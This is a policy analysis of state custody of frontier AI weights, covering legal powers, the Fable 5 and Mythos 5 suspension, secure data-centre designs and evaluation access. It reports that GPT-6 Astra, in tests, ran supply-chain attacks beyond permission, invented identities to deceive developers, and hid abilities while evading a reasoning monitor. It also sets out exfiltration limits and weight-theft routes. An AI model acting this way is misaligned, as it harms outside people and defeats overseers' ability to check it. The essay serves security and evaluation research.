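Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open models trailed closed ones by about four months. UK AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. If these estimates are right, a state could spend years and billions of dollars on a building to guard a model whose abilities would be freely available within months.

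A secure government facility would do nothing to contain open models, whose weights anyone can download. Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned in its *Recommendations* that it may be impossible to remove an ability completely once it has appeared in an open model. A ban on publishing weights would also depend heavily on other countries agreeing to it. NTIA found too little evidence at the time to justify restrictions, but it asked the government to monitor the "policymaking runway", its term for the delay between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.

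A four-month lead could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair software. Suppose a new model immediately finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and programmers can repair 40 a week. In four months (about 17 weeks) they would repair 680, and attackers with an open model could start looking for the other 320. With a seven-month lead, they would repair all 1,000 with about five weeks to spare. If they could repair 100 a week, they would finish in ten weeks, and even with the four-month lead users would have seven more weeks to install the last updates. The speed of repair matters at least as much as the length of the lead. Many users also install updates late, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was.

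Four months' warning would help much less against a biological threat. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and factories then had to make enough for everyone. Officials could use a shorter warning to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, or to stockpile masks, but they probably could not protect a whole population in that time.

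Defenders can also get this head start without state custody. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a group of partners "to secure the world's most critical software". The company ran the model itself. A state facility would have added protection against someone stealing the weights during those months and ending the head start early.

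That protection matters more than the futility argument suggests, because a facility would hold a succession of models. If a new one arrived every four months, the facility would always contain something that open models could not yet match. Custody might also lengthen that lead, because nobody can distil a model that only a few vetted officials can question. Some developers improve their models by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

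Another reason to examine closed models early, according to NTIA, is that they indicate what open models will soon be able to do. This supports a testing site more than a hosting site, because four months' warning has some value even if the state never controls the model, provided the tests do not take up most of those months.

### Property, speech and the power to compel

OpenAI gave its weights to Los Alamos willingly. The legal objection concerns a company that refuses.

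The government's most likely tool is the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the act's well-established power to put government orders ahead of other customers' from its broader powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate goods and services. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is unclear whether the act lets officials demand something a company doesn't already make. Regulations under the act let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

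Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about a demand for Claude without contractual limits, but the same distinction matters for weights. A company that has only sold access over the internet could argue that a copy of its weights is not one of its products. OpenAI would find this harder to argue after Los Alamos. The act also needs regular renewal, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran only through September 2026.

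Property law would probably affect how much the government must pay to seize a model more than whether it can seize one. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Weights that a company keeps secret seem likely to qualify as trade secrets. The Court also held that an owner who can sue for payment generally can't get a court to block a taking that the law authorises. Nobody knows how a court would value a model that might be worth billions on the market and that the government considered too dangerous to sell.

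The free-speech objection is weaker for weights than for research. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The courts treated source code, which people can read, as expression, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which is meant for machines. Weights look more like object code, although Mark and Scher stress that the case is not binding precedent.

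The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that fought those encryption controls, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. Its argument applies most directly when the state stops a company from publishing or offering a model. A company that gives the state a copy of its model and keeps another can still publish or offer it. Forced retraining would raise a different question because, as Rozenshtein notes, it could compel a company to express values it rejects.

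Forcing companies to hand over models could also do damage that courts would not repair. A company that expects the state to take any model found to be dangerous has a reason not to look very hard for dangers. Investors might decline to fund its next model, or the company might build it abroad, though it would still face the laws of the host country. The government could reduce these fears by paying a fair price and setting clear criteria in advance, but neither would help much if developers thought officials would use the power to punish them.

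### What the courts have decided

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was the nearest thing to a test. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The government never used the act against the company.

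On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had violated the statute under which it issued the label. The court noted that the threatened order would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to national security. The judge did not have to decide whether the act could force a company to supply a model, let alone its weights.

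A federal appeals court was more deferential to the government in a separate case and refused to pause the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". That case concerns a different rule and was still pending in late August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A government that demanded a model's weights in wartime would probably ask courts for the same deference.

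None of these rulings settles whether weights are property that the state must pay for, or whether the First Amendment protects them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government showed that it could control a model without holding it. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

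The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The report reportedly came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and repair its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. US officials, UK AISI and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, but this did not prevent the disagreement.

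The department acted under export control law, using an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are fairly routine for chips but the breadth of this one is unprecedented. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter itself covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security.

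Anthropic's customers had only black-box access, so it is doubtful that the company was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review points out that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The state's legal power was strongest over the weights, because giving someone access to them is a much clearer case of export. A control on weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers.

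The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, around 100 American organisations according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

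The government got a model withdrawn worldwide, and then obtained promises about later ones, without possessing any of the files. This weakens the case for custody as a way to stop a release, and it also means that keeping weights out of state hands limits state power less than opponents of custody might hope. OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners after only a request from the White House.

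But the method worked only because Anthropic ran the models on computers under its control and obeyed. Officials could not have used a letter to recall a stolen copy or a model whose weights anyone could download. The method also did not give officials a copy to run or study themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable.

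The process had few safeguards. A senior Commerce official told Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes the order as compulsory preclearance without published criteria, which Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed ten days earlier. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

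No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on 23 June, claiming "existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned. The controls lasted 18 days, whereas Anthropic waited six months for the main ruling on its supply-chain label.

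## Whether a government facility could keep weights from being stolen

A government that obtained a dangerous model would have to keep spies from stealing it. Nobody has publicly shown that any building, state-owned or private, can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which is the standard for SL5. But engineers have started designing one meant to, and their designs give a fair idea of how it would work and what it would be like to use.

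### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND published the most relevant design in August 2026. It describes a "secure inference data centre", a site that runs finished models and does no training. This makes the weights much easier to protect, because training involves constant code changes, enormous amounts of incoming data and transfers of large files between machines, each of which gives spies an opportunity. A site that only runs models can do without most of these activities, and RAND's design leaves out every feature the site does not strictly need.

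The design divides the site into separate zones, so that an intruder who breaks into one does not automatically reach the next. It connects the zones with data diodes, which are network devices whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. For example, one end of a glass fibre can have a light source and the other only a light detector. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) contrasts this with a firewall, which filters traffic according to rules. An attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall's software may be able to rewrite those rules, but no change to software can make a light detector transmit.

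RAND also wants formal verification of the most important components, including the procedures for passing data between zones. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof doesn't help if the specification overlooks something or if someone altered the chip at the factory. Simple components are also much easier to verify, which is why *AI Security Priorities* suggests that a device built only to guard weights might be easier to verify than a commercial AI chip.

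Comer and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young used a safety-engineering method in which designers decide what losses they must prevent before choosing equipment. They chose software that doesn't change, custom machines, few staff on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. They thought adding protections to a general-purpose data centre, as most companies do, had "limited upside".

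### From a question to an answer

A question could travel through such a site roughly as follows. This example combines RAND's zones and one-way links with the screening and exit limits in Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard.

1. A government analyst types a question at a terminal in a guarded room. The terminal belongs to an outer zone that contains no weights.
2. The question goes to a staging area, where software looks for hidden instructions or code that could take control of the model or the machines. A person reviews anything suspicious.
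3. An approved question passes through a data diode into the inner zone, which holds the weights.
4. A computer in the inner zone passes the question, still encrypted, to its AI chips. The chips decrypt it in memory that the rest of the computer can't read, run the model and encrypt the answer. They accept only code that the site's staff have tested and signed.
5. The answer leaves through a second diode, which points outwards. Hardware at this exit limits how much data can pass each second, and a monitoring system keeps count. Software in the inner zone may delete the model's intermediate reasoning first, to save capacity.
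6. The answer appears on the analyst's terminal.

The analyst has only black-box access throughout, so a spy who takes over the analyst's terminal gets only that access too, unless the spy also finds a flaw in the inner zone.

Two old results in computer security explain why the links run one way. If no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even if an attacker takes control of it. If a system receives nothing from less trustworthy machines, those machines can't corrupt it. A site that answers questions can't have either guarantee in full, because questions have to go in and answers have to come out. An attacker could in principle hide commands in a question and send pieces of the weights out disguised as answers.

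The diodes still help a great deal. Nobody can attack the inner zone through the exit or take data out through the entrance, so any data stolen over the network has to leave through the single exit, where the guards can limit and monitor the traffic.

### What the design gives up

RAND says that such a site "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is plausible because the design depends more on leaving out features than on inventing new technology. Data diodes already exist, and engineers can even make them from ordinary parts. Formal verification is slow and expensive, but it is an established method for small components.

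The optimistic claim is about a facility that nobody has built or attacked, and engineers haven't finished its detailed design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites RAND's own 2024 report for the view that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. The two positions are compatible if the longer estimate applies to a whole AI company, with its researchers and training runs, and the optimistic one to a small site that runs a few finished models.

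RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the site unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security work, emergencies and pilot projects. Comer and Young also assume that users can tolerate delays and interruptions. A model at the site couldn't search the web for an analyst, and engineers couldn't fix a software fault the same day, because any new code would first need testing and approval.

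These limits might hardly affect analysts who ask a model questions about secret documents. They would affect examiners much more, because examiners want to bring in new test programs and sometimes retrain the model. In emergency custody, a site could store almost any model but could run only those whose architecture its approved software supported. A new model from a company that had never worked with the site might go unused for weeks.

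### How long a theft would take

Weights are much larger than other secrets, which is a great help in protecting them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or read them out over the telephone, and that large files are harder to smuggle out unnoticed.

A facility can best use this advantage by limiting how fast data can leave. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one megabit (a million bits) per second it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to get out. The table shows how this time changes with the limit, and how much ordinary text could leave at the same rate if each token takes up four bytes.

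| Exit limit (megabits per second) | Time to send out 1 terabyte | Text the exit can carry (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 31 million |
| 100 | 22 hours | 3.1 million |
| 1 | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 years | 3,100 |

A person reads perhaps five tokens a second, so a one-megabit-per-second exit could supply about 6,000 people with a continuous stream of plain text. A site for a few hundred analysts could manage with a tenth of that capacity, and stealing the weights would then take two and a half years. The method works because the text is much smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a site would need other protections if its legitimate output were not much smaller than the model, as might happen if it produced large amounts of video.

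Defenders can tighten the limit on outgoing data further. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses extremely well while weights generally do not, so compression helps the site's users more than it helps a thief. The paper also outlines a setup in which the strongest model sends only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which writes the full reply. The limit on the strongest model's output could then be far lower than ordinary conversation would require.

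A thief could also cut the 93 days to about 46 by storing each number in the model with half as many bits, though this would probably make the model somewhat worse. But a thief who wants to stay hidden can't use the exit's full capacity, because the analysts would stop receiving their answers. If the thief used only a tenth of a one-megabit exit, the theft would take two and a half years, as long as it would through the narrowest exit in the table.

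The delay may also make the stolen model less valuable. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, a 93-day theft that began on the day of a model's release would give the thief about a month with it before a comparable open model appeared. At half a megabit per second, the theft would take six months, and anyone could download a comparable model by then. A model that its developer never released might keep its value longer.

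A slow outbound connection gives the guards time to catch a theft of the weights, but only if they are monitoring it. It does little to protect smaller secrets. At one megabit per second, 125 kilobytes can leave in a second, enough for a long technical report on how the company built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of this know-how can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, which is why these designs put so much emphasis on who may enter and what they may carry.

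### The draft SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers a more ambitious site than RAND's, one that supports training and experiments as well as finished models, because its main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. About 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators take part in the task force's technical work.

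The draft, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. A control is a single security requirement, such as having two people approve any operation on the weights. The controls and families come from a catalogue published by NIST, and the draft explains what an SL5 site must do beyond the usual version of each control. Fourteen controls cover buying equipment and checking suppliers, more than the number that cover the network.

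Thiergart and colleagues included only the measures that need years of preparation. A complete SL5 standard would also contain most of the controls that the Defense Department already requires for its secret systems. The count of 43 is therefore a poor guide to how hard SL5 is to meet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262 controls, but RAND designed them for a company to introduce within six to twelve months.

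| Part of the site | What the draft requires | Why the work must start early |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; shielding against radio signals; entrances with two interlocking doors | Builders can't easily add these to a finished data centre |
| AI chips | Memory that the host computer can't read; encrypted links between chips; protection against tampering | Chip makers have to include these features before they complete a design |
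| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with interviews at the upper levels; continuous monitoring | An employer needs a vetting system that complies with privacy and employment law |
| Suppliers | Background checks on developers; inspection for fake or altered parts | Buyers have to write the terms into contracts, including those with subcontractors |

The requirements for the building are demanding but familiar, because governments already have detailed rules for rooms where people handle top-secret intelligence. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft requires machines that hold weights to be kept in shielded cabinets inside a shielded room. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. In July 2026 a member of the task force, Luis Cosio, was due to present an adaptation of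 the government's rules to AI data centres, according to a workshop agenda published by NIST (2026).

The chips are a harder problem because no site owner controls their design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. Strong guards could make up for some of this by keeping attackers away from the chips, but they couldn't help with a chip altered before delivery.

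Screening of incoming data is weaker still. The paper describes even the best current defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Every question an analyst asks is incoming data, so a skilled attacker could probably get some malicious text past the staging area, and the site would have to rely on its signed software and narrow exit to contain the damage.

The draft also contains some of the best evidence for involving the state. It expresses doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5, because companies can't carry out the investigations the government does for security clearances. Government agencies and their contractors can also buy encryption equipment that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, and get some parts from specially approved chip suppliers. The draft would have a company's own security chief certify its building, but it questions whether this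 is as reliable as government approval.

However, the state can give companies many of these advantages without owning the site. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts as one way for companies to get better vetting. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump directed the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies in June 2026 to help industry improve data-centre security. The help could include joint testing, technical support and shared information.

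### Whether an existing site would do

IFP claims that no existing site could both make full use of a frontier model and protect it at SL5. This deserves some weight because it comes from people who helped devise SL5. But they give no survey of sites, and a government might have a suitable building that it keeps secret. The claim is best read as an expert judgement about publicly known sites.

The most common security standards were not written with AI training in mind, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. NIST did not publish its draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, until July 2026. If the official guidance is still at this stage, few operators are likely to have gone far beyond it.

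Classified government sites such as Los Alamos National Laboratory are the most obvious candidates. But CSIS cautions that the closed networks used for nuclear weapons work are "not immune to cyberattacks", and classified networks are usually designed for many users and programs, the opposite of RAND's approach. Such a laboratory could still provide fences, guards and cleared staff, and the new inner zone could be built within its grounds.

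RAND published its design after IFP's essay, so there is now at least a plan for defending a model at SL5. The design doesn't refute the essay, because a site with fixed software and few connections can't make full use of a frontier model. The two sources differ mainly on the site's purpose. A government that only needs to store and query a few finished models could start on RAND's design now, but one that wants to train models at SL5 must wait for chips and methods that may not exist before 2028.

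### The records of governments and companies

Governments have long experience protecting secrets, but they have also lost many to leaks. People often cite this record both for and against trusting the state with model weights, and there are plenty of examples to support either view.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos during the Second World War, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied many classified documents and passed them to journalists. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks. The files contained personal details that a foreign spy could use to find and pressure the staff of a secure site.

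The case most relevant to weights is a 2016 theft from the CIA, in which an employee took a collection of the agency's hacking tools from a closed network. An internal inquiry put the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that the agency didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material about a year later, partly because nobody was monitoring what users did on that system. Even a theft that took 93 days would have succeeded there. Sending 34 terabytes through a one-megabit-per-second exit would have taken more than eight years, but limiting the exit doesn't stop someone who can copy files directly from the machines.

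Companies have done no better. Weights have leaked from Meta and Mistral, and CSIS says OpenAI has reported breaches aimed at details of its models' design. In one breach, which the New York Times revealed in 2024, an intruder read employees' online discussions about the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI systems to a personal account over about a year.

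In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at about 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments. A federal review board called the intrusion preventable. The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, and Microsoft could not work out how the hackers had obtained the key.

Counting these cases would not show whether governments or companies are better at preventing theft. Governments classify many of their failures, companies prefer not to announce theirs, and undetected thefts are not counted at all. Nobody knows how many attacks each side has repelled. Foreign intelligence services have also spent decades attacking governments, while frontier AI companies have been valuable targets for only a few years. The assets differ too, since a personnel database that thousands of officials consult every day is far harder to protect than a few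 files that almost nobody needs to read.

Above all, none of these breaches happened at a site built to SL5. They reflect the average habits of large organisations, and a new facility would be worth its cost only if its security were much better than average. The cases are more useful as a guide to design. Fuchs, Snowden, the CIA employee and the Google engineer were all authorised to be where they were, so a facility that spent most of its money on keeping out remote hackers would have missed all four.

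### One site for several companies' models

A state site could hold the models of several companies at once, and a spy who broke in might steal them all. The usual reply is that a government can guard one place better than five. Good guards, vetted technicians and experienced inspectors are scarce, and a building that meets SL5 costs about the same whether it holds one model or several. If a site always kept two fully vetted people in its inner zone, as a strict reading of the draft standard would require, it would need at least nine such people working 40-hour weeks, and five sites would need at least 45.

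Suppose five companies each keep one model, and each company has a 4 per cent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance that a thief steals at least one of the five models is about 18 per cent. If all five move to a single site that also has a 4 per cent chance of a theft, the chance of any theft falls to 4 per cent, but a thief would get all five models. The average number of stolen models is 0.2 a year in both cases.

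The single site would also attract more attackers. If their extra effort raised its risk of theft to 10 per cent, a theft would still be less likely than with five separate companies, but the average number of stolen models would rise to 0.5. The better choice depends on what a thief could do with each additional model. If the five have similar abilities, one is nearly as useful as all of them, and the single site is safer. If one is good at cyberattacks and another at designing pathogens, losing both is much worse than losing either.

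This calculation assumes that the companies give up their own copies. If they keep them, as they would after most tests, the state site becomes a sixth place to attack, and the chance of at least one theft rises to about 27 per cent. The reply that fewer sites are easier to guard is therefore strongest for emergency custody, and holds only if officials can make sure that the company has deleted every other copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours keeping weights in a few places, because inspectors can watch how people use a model only if they know where every copy is.

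A government can reduce the danger by giving each company's model its own inner zone, with separate keys and staff, so that a corrupt technician could reach only one model. Thiergart and colleagues allow several inner zones but forbid direct network links between them, and they do not specify whether the zones should be in separate cabinets, rooms or buildings. Separate buildings on the same guarded land would keep most of the savings on guards and inspectors. They would not protect the models from a flaw that all the zones share, such as a weakness in the chips or approved software, and a single explosion or power failure could still disable several zones.

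## Which tests need an isolated government site

A building that could keep foreign spies out would be expensive and awkward to work in, so the case for testing models there depends on how many tests need it. Examiners can do much of their testing remotely, and more by visiting the company. The case for an isolated site is strongest when a test uses material that a state can't show to a company, or when the model might attack real systems during the test.

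### What each kind of test requires

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) list four main styles of access to a model: sampling its outputs, inspecting its parts, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They call such lists provisional because not every part of a model supports every style and future models may allow new ones. The choice of site also depends on whether the company has switched off its safeguards and whether the test material is secret.

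| Test | What examiners need | Where they can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Permission to send inputs and read outputs | Over a remote connection |
| Tests with safeguards off | A version that doesn't refuse, without the usual filters | Over a well-guarded remote connection |
| Retraining to reveal hidden ability | Training runs on the weights | Remotely, if the company runs the training for them; otherwise at the company |
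| Reading internal activity | The numbers a model computes while it works | Usually at the company |
| Comparison with classified data | Secret questions and cleared people to judge the answers | At a government site or on another classified system |

Safeguards can hide much of a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 questions about practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63 per cent, but the score rises to 90 per cent if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Examiners can narrow that range by testing a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio tested one before the release. A company can run this kind of version on its own machines and give access to a few named people, but anyone who stole their login details could misuse it.

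Retraining a model can bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss. Examiners can do this without their own copy of the weights if the company offers a fine-tuning service. They send training examples, the company runs the training, and they question the resulting model. Kembery and colleagues suggest such services as a reversible way to widen access, since a company can close a service but can't recall published weights. But the company sees the examples and decides which training methods to allow.

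Researchers study a model's internal activity by recording the numbers it computes as it answers and looking for patterns that accompany, for example, deliberate deception. The recordings can reveal the model's architecture, so companies will be reluctant to share them with outsiders. Even METR's team inside Anthropic can't normally see the architecture. Doing this work at a government site would still require the company's consent.

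### Whether black-box access is enough

The claim that serious testing needs more than inputs and outputs comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They argued that examiners who can only try inputs see a tiny sample of what a model might do and learn little about why. Examiners who have the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question would push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also retrain the model or study its parts separately. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also called for access to documents, training data and the company's own test results.

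Casper and colleagues suggested that companies could give auditors deeper access through special remote interfaces, secure rooms and legal agreements. They did not conclude that auditors should take the weights away. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and concludes that the tester must host the model. This doesn't follow, because examiners can work on the model where the company hosts it.

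Black-box tests can give officials a good reason to delay a release, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe. A model that completes a dangerous task certainly has the ability, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a better prompt or more attempts might have succeeded.

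Recent results make this weakness more serious. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. OpenAI used a second AI system to check Astra's written reasoning for deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the second system caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. It had caught nearly all of those made by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide an ability but not that it does so on its own.

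Written reasoning may also become less informative as models need less of it. UK AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If examiners can't rely on what a model writes, they have more reason to study its internal workings.

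It is less clear that looking inside a model works. In 2025 UK AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. One team trained models, some of which hid their abilities, and another tried to identify the ones that did. No method let the second team do this reliably. Models that imitated a weaker model defeated the black-box methods, and methods that read internal activity were more promising but also made mistakes. Retraining consistently recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities. These results are good evidence for giving examiners a way to retrain models, which a company can provide without handing over its weights.

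Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) that robust black-box evaluation could make outside audits more comprehensive, and that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues found little empirical evidence about what each kind of access adds.

### What UK AISI needed to test GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's tests of Astra before its release show how much examiners can learn without the weights. The institute used OpenAI's interface and could read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users don't see. OpenAI had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. UK AISI therefore had more than black-box access, but nothing in the published test design required it to hold or inspect the weights.

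UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders to complete difficult hacking exercises. In these exercises, earlier attempts had supposedly failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated a plausible reply to each of Astra's commands, so no command could reach a real network.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which slips malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

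OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a lower figure of 60 out of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention the internet. The two figures may come from different test versions or counting methods, so neither is a fixed property of the model. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 out of 500. At that rate, an examiner who ran the test 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the behaviour.

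Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead even when it had identified the reply as automated in its reasoning. It also often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. UK AISI could not tell how far this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

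Most of the limits that outside testers reported concerned time and information. UK AISI did not complete all the tests it wanted to run on whether people could monitor Astra's behaviour. Apollo Research had three days in total, with high-volume access and visible reasoning for only two. It could not compare Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to the older model's reasoning. A longer testing period and better terms of access would have fixed these problems, but a government building would not have.

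### Nuclear weapons knowledge

Examiners testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge may need to keep both the questions and the answers secret. A question about a particular design problem can reveal what weapons scientists consider important. Someone with access to classified designs has to judge whether the answer is right, and that judgement is also sensitive because it could show a would-be bomb maker which ideas work. Under American law, nuclear weapons design information can be secret whatever its source, including a company's chatbot.

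An ordinary remote connection is unsuitable because the company would receive every question. Visiting the company doesn't help much either, unless it has a classified room and staff with the right clearances. The remaining choices are to bring the model to a classified system or use a secure enclave that the nuclear laboratories trust.

In 2024 NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. Anthropic provided a model that was then near the frontier, and NNSA's experts questioned it. Wired later reported that the tests used Amazon's classified cloud. NNSA and Anthropic then developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier had been 96 per cent accurate in preliminary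 tests.

The collaboration suggests a useful division of work, in which NNSA could keep its detailed knowledge secret and give Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and Anthropic could use the list to build a filter for its public service. Outsiders can't judge the original tests because the questions and most of the findings are secret. The tests needed a classified system but not a new SL5 building, and a commercial provider could supply the machines.

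Few other subjects depend so heavily on state secrets. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is in published papers and the skills of laboratory scientists, so a non-profit such as SecureBio can write demanding tests. OpenAI also used unpublished experimental results from companies and academics in its biological tests of Astra. In cyber security, private firms know a great deal about how attackers work, but intelligence agencies know of software flaws and attack methods that no one else knows about. UK AISI pointed out in 2024 that government testers can use national-security information in their tests. Executive Order 14409 requires a classified cyber benchmark, which could therefore become a second strong case for a classified site.

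### How models reached real systems in 2026

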